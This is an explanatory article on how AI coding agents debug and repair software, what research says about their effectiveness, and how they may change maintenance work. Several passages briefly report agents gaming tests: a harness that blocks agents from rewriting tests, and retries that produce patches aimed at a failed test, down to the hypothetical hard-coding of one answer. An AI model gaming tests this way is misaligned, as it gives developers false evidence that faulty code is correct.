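# Whether AI coding assistants will improve debugging, and how they would change software maintenance

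## What debugging and software maintenance involve

Debugging is finding and fixing the mistakes that make a computer program behave wrongly. It is part of software maintenance, which covers every change people make to a program after its first release. Programmers did nearly all of this work by hand until the early 2020s, when companies began selling programming tools built on large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and code and can write both. The most capable of these tools, coding agents, can take a bug report, search the code for the cause, write a repair and submit it before anyone looks at it. Some programmers and researchers expect machines to do most repairs, some expect checking repairs to remain the bottleneck, and others expect software to become harder to maintain.

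### Faults and failures

On 29 February 2024, some self-service petrol pumps in New Zealand stopped taking payment. According to RNZ's *Finding issue behind petrol station leap day glitch took some 'head scratching'* (2024), Invenco's payment software was down for about 14 hours. The system had run for 15 years without a leap-day problem. Invenco's staff eventually found the cause in code that a recent upgrade had introduced.

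The drivers met a failure, which is wrong behaviour that someone can observe. The mistake in the code was a fault, which most people call a bug. In *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008), the software engineering researcher Bertrand Meyer describes the standard chain, in which a mistake in a programmer's thinking puts a fault into the program, and the fault produces a failure when the program runs. In the textbook chapter *Debugging*, Ko instead calls the wrong code a "defect" and uses "fault" for the wrong internal state that the code produces.

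A fault may never cause a failure, because the program may never run the faulty lines or may never run them with an input that exposes the mistake. Invenco's fault did no harm between the upgrade and the end of February. It was also a regression, meaning that a change broke something that used to work.

### The steps of debugging

Suppose the upgrade had introduced a date routine in which February always has 28 days. The payment program receives the date 29 February, treats it as invalid and refuses the card. A developer who knows only that cards are failing has to work back to the date routine.

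To **reproduce the failure**, the developer looks for inputs that trigger it on demand, here perhaps by setting a test terminal's clock to 29 February. Without this, nobody can study the failure or tell later whether it has gone. Ko notes that developers often cannot fix a bug when the report lacks clear steps for reproducing it. Once the failure is repeatable, it helps to remove whatever it does not depend on. If the date routine rejects 29 February 2024 when the developer runs it alone, the card, the pump and the network are irrelevant.

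The developer next has to **locate the fault**, which researchers call fault localisation. One simple but slow way is to run the program one instruction at a time until it departs from what it should do. Another is to start at the wrong output and trace backwards through the code that produced it. A developer can also compare a run that works with one that fails. If the program worked on 28 February and failed on 29 February, the developer would quickly suspect the date. Locating the fault tends to be the hard step. *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021) surveyed 102 programmers about a bug each had recently fixed, and they found locating it harder than reproducing or fixing it. One reason is that the code that fails can be far from the code that is wrong, or can run much later. In a large running system, the cause may instead be a configuration setting, bad data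 or another service, and engineers call the search for it root cause analysis.

**Explaining the failure** takes more than finding a suspicious line. Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* uses "diagnosis" only for a theory that explains the earlier observations, including the failure, and predicts later ones, such as the failure's disappearance after the fix. The 28-day theory qualifies because it explains both the refused cards and the absence of failures on leap days before the upgrade, and it predicts another outage in 2028 if nobody changes the routine.

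**Change the code.** A proposed change is called a patch, and there is usually more than one way to patch a fault. The developer could add a special case for 29 February 2024, correct the routine's leap-year rule, or replace the routine with a well-tried one. Close to a release, a team may leave a fault alone because the repair is too risky. Understanding the code matters for repairing a fault as well as for finding it. Ko cites research on open-source operating systems in which developers who had never read the files they changed made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

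To **check the change**, the developer repeats the steps that produced the failure and confirms that it no longer occurs, then checks that the patch has broken nothing else. The special case for 2024 would pass the first check, but the pumps would stop again four years later.

Real debugging rarely runs straight through this list, because a failed check sends the developer back to look for another explanation.

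### Tests and oracles

Most of the checking is automatic. A test runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and checks whether the result is right. A project's collection of tests is called its test suite. Developers run the suite after each change, largely to catch regressions. Meyer recommends adding a permanent test for every failure, because corrected faults often return.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. They argue that the lack of good oracles holds back automatic testing more than any shortage of inputs to try. An oracle can be a stored answer, a formal specification (a precise statement of what the program must do) or a second program that should give the same results. Checking whether the program crashes is a crude oracle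 that needs no setup. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, a person who knows what the software is for has to judge the results.

Software can pass every test in its suite and still contain a fault. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses leap years as a running example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. If the developer repaired the payment software using only the "divisible by 4" rule, tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 would all pass, but the software would still wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year. A test for 1900 would catch the fault, but only if someone thought to write it and knew that 1900 was not a leap year.

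The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general point, in a line Meyer quotes, that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's line, points out that programs with few possible inputs are an exception, because trying every input does prove such a program correct. For example, someone could run the date routine on all of the roughly 73,000 dates between 1900 and 2100. Few programs have so few possible inputs, and even this test needs a trustworthy answer for each date.

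A failing test is stronger evidence but not proof, because the oracle can be wrong too. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, where a faulty program passes, from a false alarm, where a correct program fails. If a tester forgot the 400-year exception and listed 2000 as an ordinary year, a correct program would fail the test.

The value of a test depends on where its expected result comes from. Mughal and Bilal explain that an oracle derived from the existing code takes the program's current behaviour as correct, so it is good at catching later changes but cannot detect a fault already present. They reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote oracles or acted as oracles, and in just over half of them the verdict was not based on a specification. An AI system that writes both a patch and its tests can therefore repeat the same misunderstanding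 in both.

### The kinds of maintenance

Maintainers do more than remove faults. ISO published the third edition of the international standard on software maintenance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 14764, in January 2022. The final draft, ISO's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), defines the four usual kinds of maintenance as follows; the examples apply them to the petrol pumps.

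| Kind | Purpose of the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To correct problems that someone has discovered | Repairing the date routine after the outage |
| Adaptive | To keep the software usable as its environment changes | Making the payment program run on a new operating system |
| Perfective | To improve performance, ease of maintenance, or what users get from the software | Making card approval faster |
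| Preventive | To correct hidden faults before they cause trouble in live use | Finding and repairing the date routine in January |

The standard also includes a fifth kind, additive maintenance, for new functions and features. It classifies adaptive, perfective and additive changes as enhancements rather than corrections.

Little is known about how the work divides among these kinds. Jeff Offutt's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* (George Mason University, January 2018) gives the split that textbooks repeat: 50% perfective, 25% adaptive, 21% corrective and 4% preventive. The numbers go back to studies from the early 1980s, and Offutt tells readers to treat them with caution. The definitions of the categories have also changed. Offutt's perfective 50% includes new operations, which the standard can now class as additive. His preventive 4% covers changes that make later maintenance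 easier, which the standard now classes as perfective.

### What maintenance and debugging cost

Estimates of maintenance's share of total software cost vary, and these sources support little more than the claim that it is over half. On undated reference pages, IEEE Computer Society's *What is Software Maintenance?* puts it at over half of a system's lifetime cost, while IEEE's *Software maintenance* puts it at 60 to 80%. Offutt's overview attributes the same 60 to 80% to unnamed "industry data" and also reports a 2015 textbook's claim of 90%, which it says may be an overstatement. Some of the variation must come from what each estimate counts, since adding features to a released product is maintenance under one definition and new development under another.

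If the old figures are right that corrective work is 21% of maintenance and maintenance is 60 to 80% of software's cost, then correcting faults after release takes roughly 13 to 17% of the total cost. Better debugging could save more than that, because developers also debug before release and while making every other kind of change.

Figures for developers' time vary even more. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports how 484 Microsoft developers said they had spent their previous working week. Debugging took about 9% of it, compared with 11% for coding, 12% for meetings and communication, and 5% for pull requests and code review. The survey, conducted in June and July 2024, covered only one company, and only 8% of the developers invited gave complete answers. Microsoft was also in the middle of a security drive, which may have changed how developers spent their time. The debugging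 figure covers only "debugging during development", and customer support tickets were counted separately.

Direct observation attributes a much larger share of time to debugging. For *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (2021), Alaboudi and LaToza watched 30 hours of live-streamed work by 11 professional developers on open-source projects. They counted more than 15 hours of debugging and 13 of other programming, with a new debugging episode starting after about every eight minutes of programming. Most episodes lasted only a few minutes, but the longest quarter took up most of the debugging time. The sample is tiny, people who broadcast their work may not be typical, and the study defined debugging broadly enough that an error message could start an episode. It also leaves out the meetings and paperwork that fill much of an ordinary week, so it shows debugging taking about half of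 programming time, not half of all working time.

The same paper collects earlier results, which vary widely. Studies that logged the use of debuggers, the tools for pausing a program and inspecting it, found shares of time between 0.87% and 14%, whereas developers estimated that they spent 20 to 60% of their time debugging. The logs miss debugging done without those tools, and some researchers think the developers' estimates are too high, so there is no sound basis for choosing one number. All of these measurements also predate the wide use of coding agents, so they don't describe the work as it stands in late 2026.

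### How a change reaches users

In most teams, a patch is tested and reviewed before it affects anyone. The developer prepares it on a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines to be removed and added and explains the reason for the change. A server builds the program with the change and runs the test suite. If the tests pass, one or more colleagues review the change by reading it, asking questions and often requesting alterations. A maintainer, who decides what enters the project, then either merges the pull request, which adds the change to the software, or closes it. In an open-source project, the maintainer may be a volunteer and the proposer a stranger.

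A merged repair reaches users only after a release, which may follow within minutes on a website and within months for software inside a machine. During the pump outage, Invenco's chief executive said the glitch was fixed and just needed rolling out to the affected pumps, as Reuters reported in The Financial Express' *'Leap year glitch' shuts some New Zealand fuel pumps* (2024). Measurements of AI repair therefore depend heavily on the stage at which repairs are counted. Neither passing the tests nor being merged by a maintainer establishes that a patch has stopped the failure for the people who reported it.

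### Completion tools, chat assistants and coding agents

AI programming tools differ mainly in how many of these steps they take over. A completion tool works inside the editor and suggests the next few words or lines as the developer types. GitHub Copilot began this way in 2021. Completion tools speed up writing code, including patches, but the developer still has to find the fault and run the tests.

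With a chat assistant, the developer describes the problem in ordinary language, perhaps pasting in an error message and some code, and gets an explanation or a proposed repair. The assistant can help locate and explain a fault. In its basic form, it has only the information the developer gives it and cannot run the program, so a person still has to reproduce the failure and check the result.

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads and edits files, runs the program and its tests, and uses the results to choose its next action. It can attempt every step from reproducing a failure to opening the pull request, so the developer may only have to describe the problem and review the patch. Many products now offer completion, chat and agents, so a study of "AI assistance" may concern any of them. A finding about developers who accept suggested lines is weak evidence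 about an agent that works unattended for an hour.

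## How an AI agent finds and repairs a fault

Researchers automated parts of debugging well before language models could write code. Some tools ranked the lines of a program by how likely they were to contain the fault, and others generated patches at random and tested them. Coding agents instead read the code and run it, but they depend on tests just as heavily.

One small fault can illustrate all of these methods. A shopping site shows its products 25 to a page, and this function works out how many pages it needs:

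```
def page_count(total, size):
    return total // size
```

In Python, `//` divides and drops the remainder. The function correctly returns 4 for 100 products, but it also returns 4 for 101 products when it should return 5, so the last product doesn't appear on any page.

### Ranking lines by suspicion

Spectrum-based fault localisation needs only a record of which lines each test ran and whether the test passed. A line is suspicious if it runs in the failing tests and seldom in the passing ones. Several formulas turn this idea into a number. According to *Better Automatic Program Repair by Using Bug Reports and Tests Together* (2020), most repair tools that rely on the method use the Ochiai score, a formula also known from molecular biology:

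`score = e_f / √((e_f + n_f) × (e_f + e_p))`

For a given line, `e_f` is the number of failing tests that run it, `n_f` is the number of failing tests that do not, and `e_p` is the number of passing tests that run it. The first bracket is therefore the total number of failing tests, and the second is the number of tests that run the line. A line scores 1 if it runs in every failing test and no passing one, and 0 if no failing test runs it.

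Suppose the shopping site has ten tests, and the two with 101 and 130 products fail. The line inside `page_count` runs in both failing tests and in one passing test, which has 100 products, so it scores 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. A line that loads the site's settings runs in all ten tests and scores 2/√(2 × 10), or 0.45. A developer working down the list would reach `page_count` first.

The score measures only correlation. Adding tests for 25 and 50 products, both of which pass, lowers the faulty line's score from 0.82 to 0.63, although the code is as wrong as before. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, explain that this happens because most faults cause errors only on particular inputs, so the faulty line also runs in tests that pass. Lines that always run together get the same score, whichever of them is wrong. A test that stops at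 its first failed check can also hide a fault. As *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) points out, the code that the test would have run next scores 0 if no other test covers it.

Abreu and colleagues tried the method on 120 faulty versions of seven small C programs. Ochiai gave the best rankings of the nine formulas they compared, but developers would still have had to inspect about 20% of the code on average.

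### GenProg's search

A ranking leaves the repair to a person. In 2009, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, described a system that writes the patch as well. The system, GenProg, makes random changes to a program, runs the tests and keeps the versions that do best, in imitation of biological evolution. A fuller account from 2012, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg*, sets out the procedure:

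1. Copy the program 40 times and change each copy at random, by deleting a statement, inserting a copy of another statement, or swapping two. Edits start only at statements that the failing test runs, and rarely at those that a passing test runs too.
2. Compile each copy and run the tests. A copy earns 1 point for each previously passing test it still passes, and 10 for passing the test that exposed the fault. A copy that does not compile gets 0.
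3. Select half of the copies, favouring high scores, and breed new ones by joining the first part of one copy to the second part of another. Change these at random too, and go back to step 2.
4. Stop when a copy passes every test, or after ten generations. Then undo every change that the tests do not need.

GenProg copies all the code it inserts from elsewhere in the same program. Le Goues and colleagues reasoned that a program that lacks a check in one place probably has a similar check in another. They ran GenProg 100 times on each of 16 C programs. It repaired every program at least once, and 77% of the runs succeeded. One program had a leap-year fault in the date code that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on 31 December 2008, the 366th day of that year. GenProg's patch added code for the case where exactly 366 days remained.

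In a larger trial the same year, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran an improved version on 105 faults from eight open-source programs. For 55 of them, it found a patch that passed all the tests, at a cost of $7.32 in rented computing per success, including failed runs. The trial counted any patch that passed the tests as a success, but researchers who later re-examined the patches judged most of them wrong.

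GenProg would probably have failed to repair the page-count fault. It moves whole statements and never edits inside an expression, so it cannot turn `total // size` into a formula that rounds up. It could succeed only if the program already had a suitable statement elsewhere to copy.

### What language models changed

GenProg does not use the meaning of code. It treats `page_count` and `total` as arbitrary labels, and it cannot use a customer's complaint until someone turns it into a failing test. A language model can use the names, comments, error message and complaint together, and can propose a cause in words before it changes anything. Counting pages is also a common programming task, so a model trained on large amounts of code is likely to produce a sensible repair within a few attempts.

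*DebugRepair* (Wu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares repair tools on Defects4J, a collection of 835 real faults in Java programs. AlphaRepair, which uses an earlier and smaller kind of language model, correctly fixed 110 of them with up to 5,000 candidate patches per fault. GPT-3.5 fixed 142 with a plain prompt and at most 32 candidates per fault. This result somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the researchers told it where each fault was and its training data may have included the published fixes.

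An accurate fault location helps even a language model. In its developers' tests, DebugRepair with GPT-3.5 fixed 224 of the faults when given the exact faulty lines, and 164 when given only the faulty function and the line in it with the highest Ochiai score.

### The agent loop

A coding agent usually has to locate the fault itself. A program around its language model, often called a harness, sends the model the task. The model replies with a request, such as a command to run, and the harness carries it out and returns the output. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

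*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a deliberately small harness. The agent had at most eight replies, and in each it had to either run a command, run the chosen tests, or declare the task done. It worked in a sealed environment without network access. It could read the test files but not change them, so it could not pass a test by rewriting it. Commercial agents have more tools and far larger budgets, but they work on the same principle.

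Suppose a customer found the fault in `page_count` before the two failing tests existed. The agent starts by **reading the customer's report** that a shop with 101 products shows only four pages and that the newest product never appears. The report gives a symptom and an example but does not mention division.

To **reproduce the failure**, the agent writes a short script that calls the function with 101 products and a page size of 25. The script prints 4 instead of the correct answer, 5, and the agent will run it again later to check the repair. Not every agent does this. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reproduced the failure in 55% of the cases it solved. Slightly under half of those runs produced information that helped locate the fault.

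The agent then **searches the repository**, which holds all the project's files. It looks for words such as "page", opens the files that match, and checks which other code calls the function. Some research systems provide more specialised searches. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *PRACREPAIR* to imitate human debugging. It lets the model look up a function's callers or trace where a variable gets its value. Here the agent locates the fault by reading, without a suspiciousness score, and may misidentify it.

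After reading the function, the agent can **form a hypothesis** that `//` drops the remainder, so the function never counts a partly filled last page. This explains why the page count is right for 100 products and wrong for 101. It predicts that 99 products will give 3 pages instead of 4.

The agent can **probe the program** to check that prediction, by calling the function with 99 or by printing the remainder. It could also pause the program in a debugger, although it is less clear how much debuggers help models. PRACREPAIR turns the probing into up to ten questions about what happened during the failing run and why. The model looks up the answers in a recording of the program's values and then suggests what needs to change.

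Next comes **the edit**. The function returned one page too few, so the agent adds one:

`return total // size + 1`

When the agent **reruns the tests**, the script for 101 products now gives 5, but the project's existing test for 100 products fails because the function returns 5 there too. The patch has caused a regression because it adds a page even when there is no remainder.

The failed test tells the agent what the first patch overlooked, and it **tries again**:

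`return (total + size - 1) // size`

Adding 24 before the integer division by 25 counts a partly filled page as a whole page, without adding an extra page when every page is full. For 100 products the sum is 124, which gives 4 pages, and for 101 it is 125, which gives 5.

| Products | Correct pages | Original code | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
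| 101 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 125 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

With the script and the test suite both passing, the agent stops and submits the patch.

Cheng and colleagues describe a real fault that followed the same course. A Java compression library collected bits in groups of eight but wrote each group out after seven. The first patch corrected the condition inside the loop, which removed the original error but caused a new one, because the code after the loop still assumed the old behaviour. PRACREPAIR compared recordings of the program before and after the patch. The comparison pointed to the code after the loop, and the second patch passed all the tests.

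### What running the code adds

An error message usually shows where a program failed, but the cause may lie in values missing from the message. Wu and colleagues give the example of a function that converts a number into a shade of grey. It limits the number to the permitted range and stores the result as `v`, but then calculates the shade, `g`, from the original number. An input of −0.5 stops the program with an error about an invalid colour. A model that has only the code and this message is likely to force `g` into range, which prevents the crash but leaves the wrong variable in the calculation.

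DebugRepair has the model insert print statements and run the test again. The output shows −0.5 for the input, 0.0 for `v` and −127 for `g`. Since `v` is within range and `g` is not, the code must be calculating the shade `g` from the input instead of `v`, and the model can replace the variable.

Without this step, DebugRepair's correct fixes with GPT-3.5 fell from 224 to 165. With the much newer GPT-5.5, the complete system fixed 359 faults, compared with 269 for the model alone. Those 90 extra fixes cannot all be attributed to running the code, because the system also trims irrelevant parts from the failing test and generates alternative patches.

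Lin and colleagues found much less benefit from letting agents run code. They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to resolve real issues from open-source Python projects and their patches are judged with tests they have not seen. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, attempted every task both with and without permission to run the project's code. Forbidding it lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 1.25 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. It also more than halved the amount of text that Claude Code processed.

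The ban relied on an instruction and some missing software, so Claude Code could still run tests and sometimes did. When the researchers blocked the commands outright on 100 of the tasks, Claude Code solved 63, compared with 67 when it was allowed to run them. Samples of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few percentage points.

Two of their other findings help explain the small effect. In 54 to 66% of cases, the commercial agents made a single edit and never revised it, so test results did not change the patch. And in 81 to 100% of the failures in which an agent had run tests, its final patch had passed the tests it chose to run.

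The two studies are compatible because their agents had different tests to work with. DebugRepair started with a test that exposed the fault, and kept going until the whole suite passed or its budget ran out. The SWE-bench agents had only the issue text and whatever tests they found or wrote. If an agent changes `page_count` to `total // size + 1` and reruns only the test for 101 products, the test passes and the agent has no reason to look further. Running the test for 100 products as well would expose the error. If a stronger model writes the correct formula the first time, running the tests only confirms the fix and doesn't increase the number of faults fixed.

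Agents run tests often. In 7,745 public records of SWE-bench attempts, Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task, ranging from 2 with GPT-5.2 in one simple agent to nearly 19 with some other models. Runs late in an attempt passed more often than early ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the agents' understanding improves as they work, but some of the increase would happen anyway, since a test that reproduces the fault should fail until the patch is in place.

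### Retries and memory

Within a single attempt, the model can usually see its earlier patches and their results. This helps, but if the model has taken a wrong approach, the earlier material may keep it from trying another. DebugRepair therefore allows four rounds in a session, then discards the conversation and starts again with fresh output from the program, for up to six sessions. Extra sessions raised the number of fixes quickly at first, then only slightly.

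When a whole attempt fails, the simplest response is to undo the changes and start again with the same prompt. A model's output is partly random, so a second attempt may go differently. The harness can also include a record of the failure in the next attempt. Ye and colleagues tested whether such a record helps by running GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from March 2026, on 75 real faults from Python projects. The agent failed in 181 of its 449 first attempts. The researchers retried each failure five times, once with no record and once with each of four kinds of record.

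The table gives their results and, as an illustration, what each record would contain if the agent had stopped after its first `page_count` patch. The last column counts successful retries that failed other tests in the project that the developers' own fix passes.

| Record passed to the retry | In the page-count example | Failures fixed | Broke other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the original task | 29.8% | 3 of 54 |
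| Transcript | The `+ 1` edit and the test output that followed | 39.2% | 11 of 71 |
| Lesson written by the model | "Round up only when there is a remainder" | 37.2% | 3 of 67 |
| Digest of test results | "100 products: expected 4, got 5", and the file edited | 35.4% | 9 of 64 |
| Lesson and digest | Both of the above | 39.8% | 16 of 72 |

Every kind of record did better than a plain retry, but none by enough to rule out chance. The lesson required an extra call to the model but did no better than the transcript it was based on. The larger GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern on its 85 failures, again without a clear result. Whether a retry succeeded depended far more on the fault than on the record. Of the 181 failures, 63 were not fixed in any of the five retries, and 17 were fixed in all five.

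The record mainly reduced the share of retries that ended with no edit to the code, which was 31% without a record and 14% when the agent had the transcript. Telling the agent only that its last attempt had failed did not clearly reduce this share. The record did not help the agent find the right place to edit, because nearly all the retries that changed any code already edited the right file. Some of the benefit may be specific to the eight-reply limit, since many attempts ended because the agent ran out of replies.

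Retries that had seen earlier test results broke other tests more often, as the last column of the table shows. Counting only the repairs that broke nothing reduces the transcript's lead over a plain retry from 9.4 points to 5. Ye and colleagues suggest that seeing a failed test may encourage patches aimed at that test. In the page-count example, the extreme case would be a line that returns 4 whenever the total is exactly 100. The numbers are small, and many of the broken tests checked formatting or timing, but the pattern was still present, though weaker, when the researchers left those tests out.

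In this experiment, the harness's tests always revealed that the first attempt had failed. An agent that relies on its own tests often has no such signal. Without the test for 100 products, the agent could have submitted `total // size + 1` as a finished repair instead of making a second attempt.

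## Three views of what AI repair will do to maintenance

The patch `total // size + 1` fixed the page count for the shop with 101 products but gave the shop with 100 an empty fifth page. Programmers disagree about how much mistakes like this will matter. Some expect that better models with more tests to run will stop making them. Others point out that someone has to supply the correct page count before anyone can tell that the patch is wrong. Still others worry that after several hundred such patches, no one on the staff will remember how the shop's code works.

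For short, these are the automation view, the checking view and the understanding view. They overlap, because an engineer could consistently expect machines to write nearly every patch and people to spend their days checking patches they barely understand.

### The automation view: machines will do most debugging

Some of the people who work most closely with coding agents say their work has already changed. An engineer writing for the technical publisher O'Reilly reports, "I basically do not write code anymore." Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced a new benchmark on 27 October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says that recent progress has made software engineers "dramatically more productive" and that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications.

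Anthropic looks further ahead in its essay on recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems helping to build better AI systems. The essay describes a progression from people writing all the code, through chat assistants and coding agents, to agents that delegate work to other agents, and finally to agents that design and train their own successors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites the essay's report that Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026.

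None of these statements is a complete argument about debugging. Together with the way agents work, they support this one:

1. Code gives quick and cheap feedback. A compiler or a test can reject a bad patch without waiting for a person.
2. Attempts are cheap, and many can run in parallel.
3. Models' measured ability at programming is rising fast.
4. Much maintenance is bounded and repetitive.

On these premises, machines will come to do most debugging and people will handle the exceptions. At the highest level of autonomy described in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the AI system identifies the changes a program needs, writes the code and tests, and involves a person only when it has to or for a final check.

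A company can also use feedback to train a model, by setting it many programming tasks, scoring each attempt with tests, and adjusting the model so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues surveyed recent research on AI self-improvement and concluded that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. They rank feedback signals by strength, from formal verifiers, which can prove an answer right, down to a model's opinion of its own work. Researchers have demonstrated more improvement with stronger signals.

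Some useful signals are available without anyone writing a test for the specific fault. Gu and colleagues give the example of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs unexpected inputs and watches for errors. It detected a memory error in FreeType, a widely used font library, within hours of a change to the code.

A developer who spends a day on a mistaken theory about a bug loses the day, whereas ten agents can follow ten theories at once, and the nine that fail waste only computing time. This advantage depends on feedback that can identify the one good patch. Published prices for agents' work also need checking. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) questions one striking example and calls for independent evaluation.

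The evidence of rising ability includes Cognition's observation that most coding benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning models soon score too near the top for their scores to show which is better. Gu and colleagues found that the tools of early 2025 were already suited to some kinds of maintenance. They handled large but simple jobs, such as updating every call to a library whose interface had changed, better than changes that spanned several components. Models also spotted small slips more easily than faults in how simultaneous operations interact. It remains unclear how much maintenance is simple in this sense, because the usual categories sort changes by purpose rather than difficulty.

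Anthropic's figure is weaker support than it looks because it counts the code Claude wrote but doesn't show who found the faults or decided what to change. Anthropic's staff also build the model, so they may get more out of it than most companies could. According to Chen and colleagues, the essay itself identifies choosing which research problems matter as the step where people are still needed.

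The best objection comes from a tool maker, Cognition, whose staff write in the same announcement that models struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints, and anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes, so people have to intervene. Among other things, their benchmark, FrontierCode, penalises an agent that repairs one fault but leaves a similar one elsewhere. Suppose the shop's order-history page has its own copy of the faulty division. If a customer complains about the product pages and an agent repairs only `page_count`, every test of the product pages passes, but the order history still loses its last page. The best model in the October results, Claude Opus 5.5, earned less than half of the available score overall.

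Cognition's benchmark, FrontierCode, suggests that models could learn unstated constraints. Open-source maintainers wrote down what a change must do before they would merge it, which turned these constraints into criteria that a grader can apply. Developers can then train models against those criteria, and the argument from quick feedback applies again. Agents could also request more information when instructions are vague, a proposal by Gu and colleagues that Masiero describes in the news report *Humans do it better*. Earlier benchmarks saturated quickly, which gives some reason to expect this gap to close too. But Cognition built FrontierCode partly because models could do very well on those benchmarks without closing it.

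The automation view would be less plausible if new models kept improving at tasks that come with tests, but developers still had to correct the same share of agents' repairs in real projects. It would also be less plausible if agents fixed many easy faults but developers spent no less time debugging.

### The checking view: deciding what is correct will set the limit

This view is older than language models. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) used terms from Aristotle to divide the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulties belong to software itself and lie in specifying what a program must do, designing it, and testing whether the design is sound. Accidental difficulties are incidental ones that come from the way people currently produce programs, with awkward languages or slow computers. Brooks thought each of the great advances up to then, such as high-level programming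 languages, had removed accidental difficulties.

Brooks argued that if a share `a` of all effort is accidental, a tool that eliminates it speeds up the whole job by a factor of `1 / (1 − a)`. When half of the effort is accidental, a perfect tool doubles productivity. A tenfold gain requires `a` to be at least nine-tenths, and Brooks did not believe it was. He considered AI specifically, and imagined a "debugging assistant" that would begin with general suggestions and propose more particular hypotheses and tests as it incorporated more of the system's structure. He expected such tools to help mainly by giving inexperienced programmers the accumulated knowledge of the best ones.

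Debugging contains both kinds of difficulty. Everyone agrees that 101 products at 25 to a page need five pages, so repairing the division in `page_count` is accidental work in Brooks's sense. But for a new shop with no products, the corrected function returns 0. That may be right, or perhaps the shop should show one page saying that products are coming soon. The answer is not in the code, and the shop's owner may never have thought about the question. A mathematical proof would not help either, because even perfect verification establishes only that a program meets its specification. Brooks notes that much of the essential work is "the debugging of the specification".

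Several recent writers hold some version of this view. In March 2025, Gu and colleagues wrote that AI could eventually take over most routine development, with people deciding "what to build and how to balance difficult tradeoffs". The engineer writing for O'Reilly applies Brooks directly, finding that agents have removed the accidental complexity and left the essential part, which "was always the hard part". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

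Applied to maintenance, the argument runs:

1. A repair is right or wrong only in relation to what the software ought to do.
2. Tests and specifications record only part of what it ought to do.
3. AI improves fastest where a check already exists, so it helps least with the unrecorded part, which people have to supply.
4. Cheap patches increase the number of changes that need a person's judgement without making each judgement much quicker.

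If so, specification, testing and review will limit how fast anyone can repair software, however cheap patches become.

The second premise is hard to dispute. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of an item on a screen that turns completely transparent when the user drags it. Nobody writes a test for this, because nobody thinks of it. A longer specification helps only up to a point. Two engineers who follow the same one will still write programs that behave differently in many small ways, and a specification detailed enough to prevent this would more or less be the program.

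The third premise has less direct support. Chen and colleagues found that every branch of self-improvement research is limited by the reliability of whatever judges the results. They add that better verifiers do not solve the earlier problem of choosing what is worth evaluating. Kapoor and colleagues rely on tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Debugging is usually easier to check than research, because a developer who can reproduce a failure can at least see whether it has gone, so the chasm may be narrower for repair.

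Cognition's benchmark suggests how much work it takes to make judgement checkable. More than 20 experienced open-source developers worked on it, and each spent over 40 hours per task. A benchmark needs more precision than an ordinary review, but these developers also knew the code already because they maintained it.

Some judgements are hard because they involve a trade-off. Gu and colleagues point out that the fastest version of a program may be hard to read, and that the best choice can depend on the hardware, so a high level of AI autonomy may not be desirable in such cases. Repairs also involve trade-offs. Masiero says that fixing one memory error can mean changing how the whole program manages memory, and whether that is worth doing depends as much on the program's future as on the error.

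The strongest argument on the other side is that for many faults nobody disputes what is correct. Drivers, petrol stations and Invenco all wanted the pumps to take cards on 29 February. Machines can also do a growing share of the checking. Gu and colleagues describe a system at Meta that takes an engineer's description of the kinds of fault they are worried about and generates tests to catch them. While Cognition was auditing its benchmark, its agent found a security vulnerability in code a project had already accepted. An agent could likewise notice that nobody had decided what an empty shop should show, and ask the owner, who could answer in a minute. Brooks believed that the conceptual work took most of the time, but he never measured how much effort was accidental. The accidental share may also be larger in debugging than in software development as a whole.

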